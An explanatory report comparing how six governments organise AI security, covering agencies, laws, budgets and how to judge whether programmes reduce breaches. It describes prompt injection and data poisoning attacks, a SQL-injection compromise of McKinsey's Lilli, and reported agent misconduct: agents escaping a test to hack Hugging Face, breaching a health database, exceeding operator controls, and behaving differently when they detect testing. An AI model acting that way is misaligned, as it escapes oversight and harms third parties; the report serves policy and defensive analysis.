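# National AI security ecosystems: what government, industry and researchers do, and whether it improves security

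## What AI security is and who provides it

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack or misuse, and protecting other systems from attacks carried out with or by AI. Ministries, cyber agencies, standards bodies, testing institutes, security firms, universities and the organisers of hacking contests each do some of this work, and together they form a country's AI security ecosystem. Governments divide the work differently (in South Korea the state leads), but they all spend money on it to reduce the number of successful attacks. Their spending is fairly easy to find out, but it is much harder to tell whether fewer attacks succeeded.

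The term "AI security" has widened. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 specialists, describes an early field that studied how to fool image classifiers and corrupt their training data. Models then did narrow jobs such as fraud detection. Once companies began to build general-purpose models into their products, the field expanded to include the theft of models, the use of AI by defenders and the containment of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions in software on their own to reach a goal. Some writers also use the term for AI's whole place in national security strategy, which is a different subject.

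### Three tasks

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides AI security into three areas: protecting AI systems (Secure), using AI for defence (Defend) and resisting attackers who use AI (Thwart). The profile is still a draft, and NIST now calls it the *Cyber SI Profile* because US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

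Protecting AI systems starts with their inputs. A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in the data, a technique called prompt injection. *Beware the poisoned prompt* (Collard, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in AI office software that let hidden instructions in an email extract sensitive documents without the user clicking anything. (Collard works for KnowBe4, a security vendor.) *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the Chinese cloud company also used the technique, sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions as an anti-abuse measure, and that it now says it will stop.

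Attackers can also compromise a model earlier, through its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 malicious documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison, but they are easy to poison if the number of documents needed stays constant. The models tested were much smaller than today's frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time), so applying the result to those is an extrapolation.

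Another threat is theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Gekker and colleagues put the research investment behind such weights in the billions of dollars. The court case they cite involved a similar theft. It ended in the conviction of an ex-Google engineer who had taken AI trade secrets, thousands of pages in all, to benefit China. The stolen material included chip designs and software for training advanced models.

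Defenders use AI mostly to handle large volumes of information. Megas and colleagues mention security teams that use it to pick out the real threats among many alerts and to suggest responses during an attack. Developers have also begun to give defenders early access to models. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that in April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model with a focus on cyber security, to only a small group of organisations so that they could prepare their defences. OpenAI and Google followed with restricted releases of their own.

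Attackers benefit from AI too, and the least skilled may benefit most. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes a near-novice who broke into at least 14 companies by giving vague, misspelt instructions to two commercial coding agents. Sometimes there is no human attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses the term "control incident" for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks its operator's controls.

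AI security and ordinary cyber security overlap in practice. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes how the security firm Codewall used an AI agent to attack Lilli, the consultancy's in-house AI system, in early 2026. The agent got in through an SQL injection, a technique from the 1990s that inserts commands into a database query. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that govern how it answers more than 43,000 employees, and an intruder with write access could have changed them unnoticed. Evidence about ordinary cyber security programmes is therefore relevant to AI security, though more so when the weak point is ordinary software than when it is the model itself.

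### Who contributes what

Ministries fund programmes and draft laws that set firms' duties and the penalties for breaching them. The UK government's *Tough new laws to strengthen the UK's defences against cyber attacks* describes a November 2025 bill on cyber security in general, which would tie penalties to a company's turnover. The bill would also let the Technology Secretary instruct regulators, and the hospital trusts and water companies they oversee, to take specific precautions when national security is at risk.

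A cyber agency watches for attacks, warns likely victims and helps them recover. Gekker and colleagues point out that government agencies have attack tools and intelligence that private security teams cannot get, and could use them for red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A lab that has passed tests by its own staff may still not have faced attacks like those a hostile intelligence service could carry out.

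Standards bodies define what "secure" means so that buyers, suppliers and auditors can apply the same test. This includes setting a common vocabulary. For example, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 18 December 2026, classifies attacks on AI by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Standards also make certification possible, which is a formal finding that an organisation or product meets a standard.

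An AI security institute is a government body whose staff can test advanced models themselves. Its distinctive work is testing models before the public can use them. The UK has the AI Security Institute, and the US has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of NIST. People with these skills are scarce and work throughout the ecosystem. Hamin's co-authors on the NIST draft, for example, include a member of the UK institute, a Northeastern University professor and an employee of the voice-AI company ElevenLabs.

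Security firms sell labour and tools for red-teaming, monitoring and audits. They often find flaws that the owner's checks missed, as Codewall did at McKinsey. They also profit from alarm about security. Codewall sells automated attack testing, and Edward Kiledjian, an independent analyst quoted by The Decoder, thinks the firm probably found a serious flaw but overstated what it had demonstrated.

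Universities train the specialists everyone else hires, and they study problems that have no paying customer yet. Public funders steer some of that research. *Securing AI Systems* (D'Amico, 2026) reports on a two-day meeting that the US National Academies held in April 2026 at the request of the National Science Foundation. The meeting will inform an issue paper on research priorities for securing AI. Microsoft, Meta and Qualcomm sent speakers, so companies also have a say in the academic agenda.

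A contest offers prizes to teams that find vulnerabilities and, in some formats, to teams that repair them. It draws skilled people to the problem for a short time, shows employers who is good, and produces a number that an official can announce within days. But repairing software outside the contest is up to its maintainers.

### Why firms left alone spend too little

Companies have reasons to protect themselves, so public involvement needs a justification. The usual one is that companies don't bear all the losses when their security fails.

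Suppose a software company knows of a flaw in its product that would cost £2m to fix. If it is not fixed, it will cost the company £1m and other people, including its customers, £4m. The company does not fix the flaw, because it would spend £2m to save itself £1m. But the fix would have prevented £5m of losses, for a net gain to society of £3m.

In this example, a government could change the company's decision with a grant towards the fix, or a fine for leaving the flaw, of more than £1m. It would not need to make the company answer for the whole £4m. The UK government's stated aim for its turnover-based penalties is that "cutting corners is no longer cheaper than doing the right thing". Real regulators have a harder task because neither they nor the company know the figures in advance.

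AI makes the problem worse in some respects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. Competition also discourages investment in safety, since a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one who does not. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds limited evidence on how well these work in the long run. AI agents can also harm third parties. The economic model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) assumes that one firm's agents may impose costs on other firms, which investors in AI capacity have no reason to take into account.

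None of this is unique to AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) treats incentives in AI safety as similar to those in information security, where governments have long been able to choose between holding firms liable after harm occurs and imposing requirements beforehand. In theory, firms can overspend on security as well as underspend. When attackers choose among targets, one firm's better security may simply divert them to another, and firms can then spend too much competing not to be the weakest.

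The sums at stake are large, at least for cyber security in general. SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025) cites UK government research that puts the cost of significant attacks at about £14.7bn a year, or 0.5% of GDP. This total does not separate the victims' losses from the costs to everyone else, and the underinvestment argument depends on that split.

### Why older partnerships may not fit

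Governments have often dealt with underinvestment through public-private partnerships, in which the state shares costs or expertise with companies. Gekker and colleagues doubt that these will carry over easily to AI. In the partnerships they consider, the government was the main developer of the technology and could set security requirements from the start, but a few private labs control the critical capabilities in frontier AI. Threats also change as quickly as the models, and global competition may lead a lab to see heavy security spending as a handicap.

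They still want partnerships because they think companies cannot provide the hardest protection alone. Using a scale of security levels from RAND, a US research institute, they estimate that a lab could use private money to defend itself against moderately sophisticated attackers within about a year, and against highly sophisticated ones within two to three years. Defence against a state with a billion-dollar budget would take at least five years and the active help of national security agencies, which can provide secure sites and counterintelligence. The time horizons seem mismatched, since a RAND analysis they cite found that US partnerships often run for more than twenty years, while they expect some AI vulnerabilities to become irrelevant within months.

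The argument fits defence contracting better than it fits other sectors. Finance, energy and healthcare have long been at least partly in private hands, and Gekker and colleagues themselves describe the information-sharing centres in those sectors as a success, though they give no figures. So private control may rule out some kinds of partnership but leave others workable.

The evidence behind the agenda is also expert opinion. Fourteen people scored the priorities at a workshop, and seven more judged how difficult each would be. Partnerships ranked sixth for importance and were not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI labs and governments. According to the disclosure statement, the recommendation on partnerships could expand Irregular's market. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs that this had influenced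 the agenda.

### From money spent to breaches avoided

A security programme is meant to work in steps. Funding or rules lead to activities such as tests, audits and contests, which find flaws. Somebody then fixes the flaws, and attackers succeed less often or do less harm when they succeed. Everything up to and including the repairs is the programme's output, and only the change in the number of breaches or the harm they do is an outcome.

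Each link can fail, as the McKinsey case shows. Lilli's database had been in production for two years, and conventional scanners had missed the flaw, so scanning had produced no finding. Codewall then found the flaw and reported it under McKinsey's disclosure policy. This is coordinated disclosure, a private report to whoever can fix the problem, made before any publication. McKinsey repaired the flaw within a day of being notified, an interval called the time to fix. The last link, from repair to prevented breach, can't be confirmed. An outside forensic firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data, but nobody can say whether a criminal would have found the flaw the following month.

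Finding a flaw in an AI model is less likely to lead to a fix than finding one in ordinary software. Megas and colleagues note that some vulnerabilities are hard to remove because they are inherent in the model or its training data. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI and supports continuous monitoring and updating. On that view, a count of "fixed" flaws goes out of date sooner for a model than for a database.

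Most published figures come from early in the chain, where data are easiest to collect. In a typical example, the World Economic Forum found in 2025 that 37% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment (cited by Gekker and colleagues). This figure measures activity, and an organisation with such a process can still deploy something dangerous.

A fair test of a programme needs a baseline, a comparison group and an outcome measure. Suppose firms in a programme suffered 100 breaches the year before it began and 80 the year after, a fall of 20 from the baseline. If breaches at similar firms outside the programme fell from 100 to 85 over the same period, then 15 of the 20 would probably have been avoided anyway, and the programme's own effect is about five. Without the comparison group, an evaluator would attribute the whole fall to the programme. The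 two groups also have to be alike at the start, which is hard to ensure when firms choose for themselves whether to seek certification.

Recorded breaches are a flawed outcome measure because firms that monitor their systems better notice more of them, so a good programme can raise the recorded number while the true number falls. Definitions also differ. Gekker and colleagues complain that knowledge of past cyber operations is scattered across incident reports, academic case studies and intelligence products that describe events inconsistently, and they propose a shared dataset that would record the same variables for each case.

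## How six governments divide the work

The United States, Britain, the European Union, China, Singapore and Japan have similar sets of agencies but give them very different powers. The EU counts here as one government because it makes product and AI law for its 27 member states, although they keep their own cyber agencies, police and intelligence services.

What each government can do depends largely on where the AI developers are. Most of the leading labs are American, so the US government can buy from them, share intelligence with them and restrict their exports. China has its own developers and controls whether they may offer a service to the public. The other four mostly use models built elsewhere. They can regulate the hospitals, banks and power companies on their territory, and the EU also regulates anyone who sells into its market, but they struggle to find out what happens inside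 American labs.

### The United States

Two presidential documents of June 2026 allocate most of the work. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mainly about defending government and private systems against attackers who use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is about AI in the military and the intelligence agencies, and its definition of AI security covers only the protection of AI systems. Most of the deadlines are between 30 and 120 days. Neither document comes with a budget, but the order asks the White House budget office to check whether existing grant programmes have money to spare for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities.

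The US Treasury's role surprised people. It leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, and it shares responsibility with the NSA and CISA for the government's dealings with developers of frontier models. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier. It already looked after the security of the banking sector, though, and its secretary, Scott Bessent, called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices, found little public information about which Treasury offices would do the new work or how much capacity they had.

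The NSA collects signals intelligence and protects classified networks. Under the order, it helps build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks, and its director decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government early access to such a model. NSPM-11 also requires the NSA's AI Security Center to develop partnerships with AI companies, which may include threat intelligence, joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff and security research that companies cannot undertake alone. This is close to the help that Gekker and colleagues thought labs would need against a hostile intelligence service, though it extends only to "willing" companies. One aim of the partnerships is to stop malicious distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of an American one.

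CISA defends the federal government's civilian agencies and can issue them binding directives, so American policy is compulsory in this area. The order told CISA to use those directives to speed up the agencies' defences. CISA must also help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models in some cases.

The Commerce Department got a smaller role than people expected. Under the order, its standards agency, NIST, is only consulted, and NSPM-11 does not mention Commerce, even though NIST's testing centre (now CAISSI) already had voluntary agreements with the frontier developers. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others in industry wanted a civilian agency, rather than an intelligence agency, to do the evaluations. The centre has kept at least some of the work. In October Sean Cairncross, then national cyber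 director, said that government and industry were collaborating with it on testing and guardrails (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

CISA, the agency with the most hands-on duties, has lost the most people. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts* reports that its staff fell 28%, from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 in December. Its acting director said in March 2026 that the number had fallen further during a shutdown of its parent department. On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire more than 400 others, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. A week earlier, figures cited at a Senate hearing had put the agency nearly 1,000 people below its January 2025 level. Even if those figures don't yet count the 200 recruits, the roughly 600 new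 and planned hires would fill only about 60% of the gap.

The administration's 2027 budget request, however, would cut CISA's funding and staff. MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* puts the proposed cut at $385 million and about 867 posts, while ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise 'serious concerns'* gives about $700 million and 900 jobs. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to run CISA, told senators, "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security." That may be true, but nobody has measured the effect of the cuts already made. The Democrats who asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to investigate wrote that little is known about how the cuts affected CISA's programmes. A former senior official quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* said the agency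 was "undoubtedly doing less", which describes its output rather than the effect on security.

Responsibility for coordinating US work on AI security has changed during 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which had a staff of a few dozen, led much of the drafting of the June order. On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force, which *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes as led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cyber security and standards for advanced models. Its charter also proposes examining whether AI labs should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, according to *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times). CISA has no part in the force (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise,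 partnership challenges*).

In November the White House said it would move its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, and would fold the cyber director's office into the new structure. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* notes that the White House gave no completion date. By then the administration had removed Cairncross. *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (Arcand, 2026) reports that the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, was standing in and that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was the nominee to replace him. Over six months, the right person for a company to call about AI security would have changed more than once.

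**The White House Accord.** On 29 September executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and attempts to get into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord does not name a common auditor or set a common testing method.

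The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this "self-policing" with the June order, under which the government would at least look at models before release. The signatories did allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

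On 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Their board committees "will aim to" meet by the January date to review compliance. The companies have only four weeks to find an auditor for a kind of audit that hardly exists yet. Each will also choose and pay its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but they work to common standards and answer to a regulator.

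Some US officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the final text forbids that approach, with nothing in the relevant section authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But the government has other ways to press companies. Within weeks of the order, Commerce used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. NSPM-11 directs security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and waivers can last at most a year. It also requires the agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or otherwise, that no supplier can disable or materially change an AI system that the military depends on.

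That last rule shows that the agencies and their AI vendors depend on each other. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the national security agencies rely on AI infrastructure they do not own, cannot replicate and cannot easily stop using. A threat to cancel a contract is weak if the agency has no good substitute, which is presumably why the memorandum also directs agencies to buy from several vendors.

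**Universities.** *AI Forge* describes a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with the National Science Foundation and NIST's testing centre. It gives university teams access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power, which few universities could pay for. The research covers interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control (keeping it within its operator's intentions) and robustness against attack. DARPA justifies the programme with a version of the underinvestment argument, that the problems of AI for life-or-death military use have no immediate commercial payoff.

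Eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met in January 2026 to agree on the list of problems. One is sandboxing, or confining an AI agent to a space where it can do no harm. Under the guide, teams should assume that the agent may be untrustworthy. Checking every action in advance would slow the agent too much, so DARPA suggests requiring prior approval only for high-stakes actions and using later or statistical checks for the rest. Another problem is that a capable agent can work out that it is being tested and behave accordingly, so test results are a poor predictor of what it will do in use.

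### Britain

The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates policy, leads on national cyber defence. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports that Security Minister Dan Jarvis is to run a cross-government programme against cyber attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is the UK's cyber agency. It handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in the latest year for which Jarvis gave figures, more than double the year before. The AI Security Institute is working with the NCSC on how to respond when an AI agent causes an incident. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that work in October. The Cabinet Office published it jointly with both bodies and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

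The UK has two plans with similar names. The Government Cyber Action Plan, published early in 2026, covers departments' own systems and the public services that depend on them. The National Cyber Action Plan is supposed to cover the wider economy. It was first due by the end of 2025 but has still not appeared. Ministers postponed it in July when Keir Starmer resigned, then missed a mid-November date. Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reports that officials now aim for 9 December. A House of Lords committee said in November that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyber attacks by hostile states.

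The money is clearer than the strategy. Martin lists the sums in the October 2026 budget:

- £120m over four years for the AI Security Institute
- £70m for a centre at the NCSC that uses AI to hunt for vulnerabilities
- £60m for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government and critical infrastructure networks
- £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit, to deal with threats from AI agents that act autonomously

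The NCSC centre and Cyber Shield together make up the £130m for AI cyber defence reported in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026). In April the government had also promised £90m over three years for cyber resilience, including that of small and medium-sized businesses.

Cyber Shield is the most ambitious item. The NCSC imagines "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against attacks as they happen. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asks whether the red agents' findings will "simply disappear into the abyss". Rik Ferguson of the security firm Forescout worries more about the blue agents. He says the wrong defensive action in a hospital or factory can do as much damage as the attack. Both work for companies that sell security products, and both broadly support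 the idea.

Britain mostly relies on companies to take part voluntarily. Its Cyber Resilience Pledge, which covers cyber security in general, commits signatories to making cyber security a board responsibility, joining the NCSC's free Early Warning service, and requiring Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed certificate, across their supply chains. According to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, a minister wrote to the leaders of over 180 large businesses to encourage them to sign. Signatories appear on a public list as examples of good practice. The supply-chain condition could matter most, because a supplier that hasn't signed the pledge may still have to get certified to keep a customer.

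In the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), Jarvis told AI developers that Britain would not secure its critical infrastructure by buying off-the-shelf products, and invited them to develop defences jointly with the government. A lab that accepts will learn a lot about the weak points of British infrastructure, so the government will have to trust it, but Jarvis did not say on what terms.

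The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would base penalties on turnover, is in the House of Lords, and Martin reports that nobody expects enforcement before 2028. Ministers say they will explore adding AI risks to the bill, including the reporting of serious AI incidents. They will also consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches. New liability rules could affect software companies more than the pledge does, since the companies might have to pay for some of their customers' losses.

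Universities take part mainly through public funding and recognition. The NCSC and a state research council recognise some as Academic Centres of Excellence in Cyber Security Research, and the AI Security Institute gives grants to outside researchers.

### The European Union

Of the six governments, the EU has the most binding law on AI developers outside its own territory. Anyone who wants to sell in the EU has to comply, wherever they are based.

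The AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2025, makes the security of AI systems a legal requirement. Providers of the most capable general models, which the law presumes to include any that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train, must test their models against attack, report serious incidents and adequately protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. A provider whose model weights are stolen may therefore have broken the law. The European Commission can fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, the Act requires measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to cause errors.

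The Cyber Resilience Act is a general cyber security law that covers products with digital elements, from door locks to operating systems. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. The Act's main requirements, including security updates during a product's support period, apply from December 2027. A separate directive, NIS2, sets duties for operators of essential services. Member states must pass national laws to implement it, and many missed the October 2024 deadline.

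No single EU body coordinates this work. The Commission's AI Office, which had more than 125 staff while it was still hiring, supervises general-purpose AI models. National authorities check most other products and run their own incident response teams. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, supports them with advice, exercises and a vulnerability database. Manufacturers send their warnings to both ENISA and the national teams. ENISA's 2025 budget was under €30m, a fraction of CISA's, because it does not defend anyone's networks. In January 2026 the Commission proposed expanding ENISA's role.

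The AI Act describes the duties for general-purpose models only briefly, so the Commission asked independent experts, many of them academics, to draft a code of practice. Hundreds of organisations, including companies, commented on it. Developers can sign the code and use it to show compliance, or show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

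### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. It coordinates ministries that have their own powers, including those for industry, police and state security. Under 2023 rules, a firm must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that might influence opinion.

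China's national standards committee on cyber security, TC260, writes much of the test. Its members include officials, companies and universities. In 2024 it required providers of generative AI to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The questions mostly cover what the model tells users, including about politics. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and a system can satisfy the regulator on content but still be easy to break into. The number of services that have passed the assessment is therefore weak evidence about AI security.

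China's rules on software vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, are more directly relevant to AI security. A company that learns of a flaw in its network product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Nobody may publish the flaw before a fix is available without consulting the authorities, or pass unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. The rules apply to ordinary software and hardware, so they would also cover flaws in the software around an AI product.

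The ministry takes the first duty seriously. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool that millions of programs used. The company told the tool's American maintainers, as coordinated disclosure requires, but did not promptly tell the ministry. In December the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months.

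A fast report to the state can help defenders, since the ministry can warn operators before criminals learn of the flaw. It also gives the state a supply of unfixed flaws. In 2023, researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traced how reports could reach the Ministry of State Security, which conducts espionage. In 2022, Microsoft had suggested that the rules probably explained an increase in the use of unpublished flaws by Chinese state hackers. But Microsoft compared one year with the next, without a control, and hackers' use of such flaws varies a great deal from year to year. The evidence that companies' reports can reach the intelligence service is stronger than the evidence of how many attacks resulted.

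### Singapore and Japan

Singapore has capable agencies but no frontier lab. A 2018 law lets its Cyber Security Agency inspect operators of critical infrastructure and require them to report incidents. Staff at the agency's national cyber defence operations centre watch for attacks and coordinate the response. A national strategy published on 13 October 2026 will expand the centre and add a tool, due in 2027, that blocks access to known malware and phishing sites. Nanyang Technological University hosts the country's AI Safety Institute, whereas in Britain a government body does this work.

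None of these powers extends to the developers. K Shanmugam, the minister who coordinates national security, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon in October and asked them to tell governments immediately when something goes wrong. The request followed an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health database, according to the AsiaOne article *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies," Shanmugam said. A small state could require this reporting by law, but a lab that objected could stop serving its market without losing much. The labs' cooperation probably depends more on their reputation and on how many governments ask for the same thing.

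Shanmugam also thought that governments should be careful about who gets the best AI security tools, which he compared to powerful weapon systems. This has a drawback for a country like Singapore. If the US government and American labs decide who counts as a trusted partner, Singapore's defenders need their approval to get the tools.

Japan relies on cooperation too, though it has some model developers of its own. Its 2025 law on AI set up a strategic headquarters under the prime minister and lets the government investigate misuse and give guidance. The law contains no penalties, so companies' duty to cooperate amounts to a strong request. Another 2025 law, on active cyber defence, is much tougher. It allows the authorities to analyse some internet traffic and disable servers that attackers are using, and it will require critical infrastructure operators to report incidents. A National Cybersecurity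 Office has coordinated cyber defence since July 2025. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which works with other government bodies and outside experts, signed an agreement with Anthropic in October 2025 to cooperate on how to evaluate AI systems.

Both countries therefore use compulsion against attackers or domestic operators, but diplomacy with the labs. Britain is in a similar position. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said much of the technology the country's public services and national security will rely on comes from abroad.

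### Voluntary, binding or state-directed

Supporters of voluntary partnership say that each side has something the other needs. Jarvis says the government has classified intelligence, companies have the engineers and the commercial speed, and "neither industry nor government can close that gap on their own." Cairncross argued against going further, saying that once a government enters the field, it develops a tendency "to want to adjust the dials directly", which is hard to reverse and would slow innovation while the US is ahead of China.

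Critics object that nobody can enforce voluntary promises. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said of the October plans in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*: "There is no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Representative Lori Trahan similarly said the American task force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company is keeping a commitment if they don't know what it is. The American administration kept its framework for early access to models private, which also annoyed smaller labs, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). In its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation told the president that the framework "must be public".

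Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that it gets results sooner. Cairncross said that engineering work to improve systems' awareness had grown tenfold since July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Even if this is right, it measures effort rather than results. Clayton expects governance to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve handle risk. His examples better support critics of the voluntary approach, since both bodies have legal powers to examine and punish firms, and those powers back up their dialogue.

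The first argument for binding rules is accountability. Narayan argues that if the state cannot "exercise meaningful control over the technologies on which our country depends", the public cannot either. The second argument is economic, since a common rule would remove the competitive disadvantage of spending on security.

Opponents say that law is slow and soon out of date, and they have good evidence. The British bill took more than four years to reach Parliament, while the accord's signatories had about three months after signing to appoint auditors. The European Commission itself proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

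But Martin reports that the core provisions of the British law were complete in 2022 and that successive governments then failed to introduce them, so the difficulty of writing the law explains little of the delay. Supporters can also point to the European method, in which the statute sets the duty and a code of practice, which is quicker to revise, fills in the detail. This method does more to keep laws up to date than to get them passed. The same would be true of the accord if Congress ever took up its suggestion that the steps might become law.

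State direction goes further than regulation because the state decides what companies hand over and when. Xi Jinping gave the standard justification in 2014: "Without cybersecurity there is no national security." On this view, a vulnerability in widely used software is a matter of national defence, so a company has no right to withhold it. The objection is that the same ministry system protects networks and breaks into them. Some researchers will stop reporting vulnerabilities if they think their reports may be used as weapons, and users of foreign products will stay exposed in the meantime.

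The US has a formal process in which agencies weigh whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it for intelligence work. They mostly apply it to flaws they have found or bought themselves, while Chinese rules make companies supply flaws to the government. The EU's new duty is closer to the Chinese rules because it also makes companies report flaws to public bodies, and dozens of security specialists warned in 2023 that governments might misuse the reports. But it covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so a spy agency would learn less new information from the reports.

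Every government mixes these approaches. The US is the most outspoken against regulating AI, but it gives orders to its own agencies and has used export controls on a model. Britain's Cyber Shield would be a state-run system. Nobody has shown that their approach leads to fewer breaches, and comparing national breach totals would not settle the question, because some countries are more attractive targets.

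| Government | Coordinator | Binding or voluntary | Main lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House, with the Super Intelligence Force since October 2026 | Voluntary for AI developers, binding on federal agencies | Contracts, shared intelligence and export controls |
| Britain | Cabinet Office, with the NCSC as technical authority | Mostly voluntary; a bill on essential services is in Parliament | Expert testing, public funding and joint development |
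| European Union | European Commission, with ENISA and national authorities | Binding | Access to the single market, backed by fines |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Binding | Permission to offer services and compulsory vulnerability reports |
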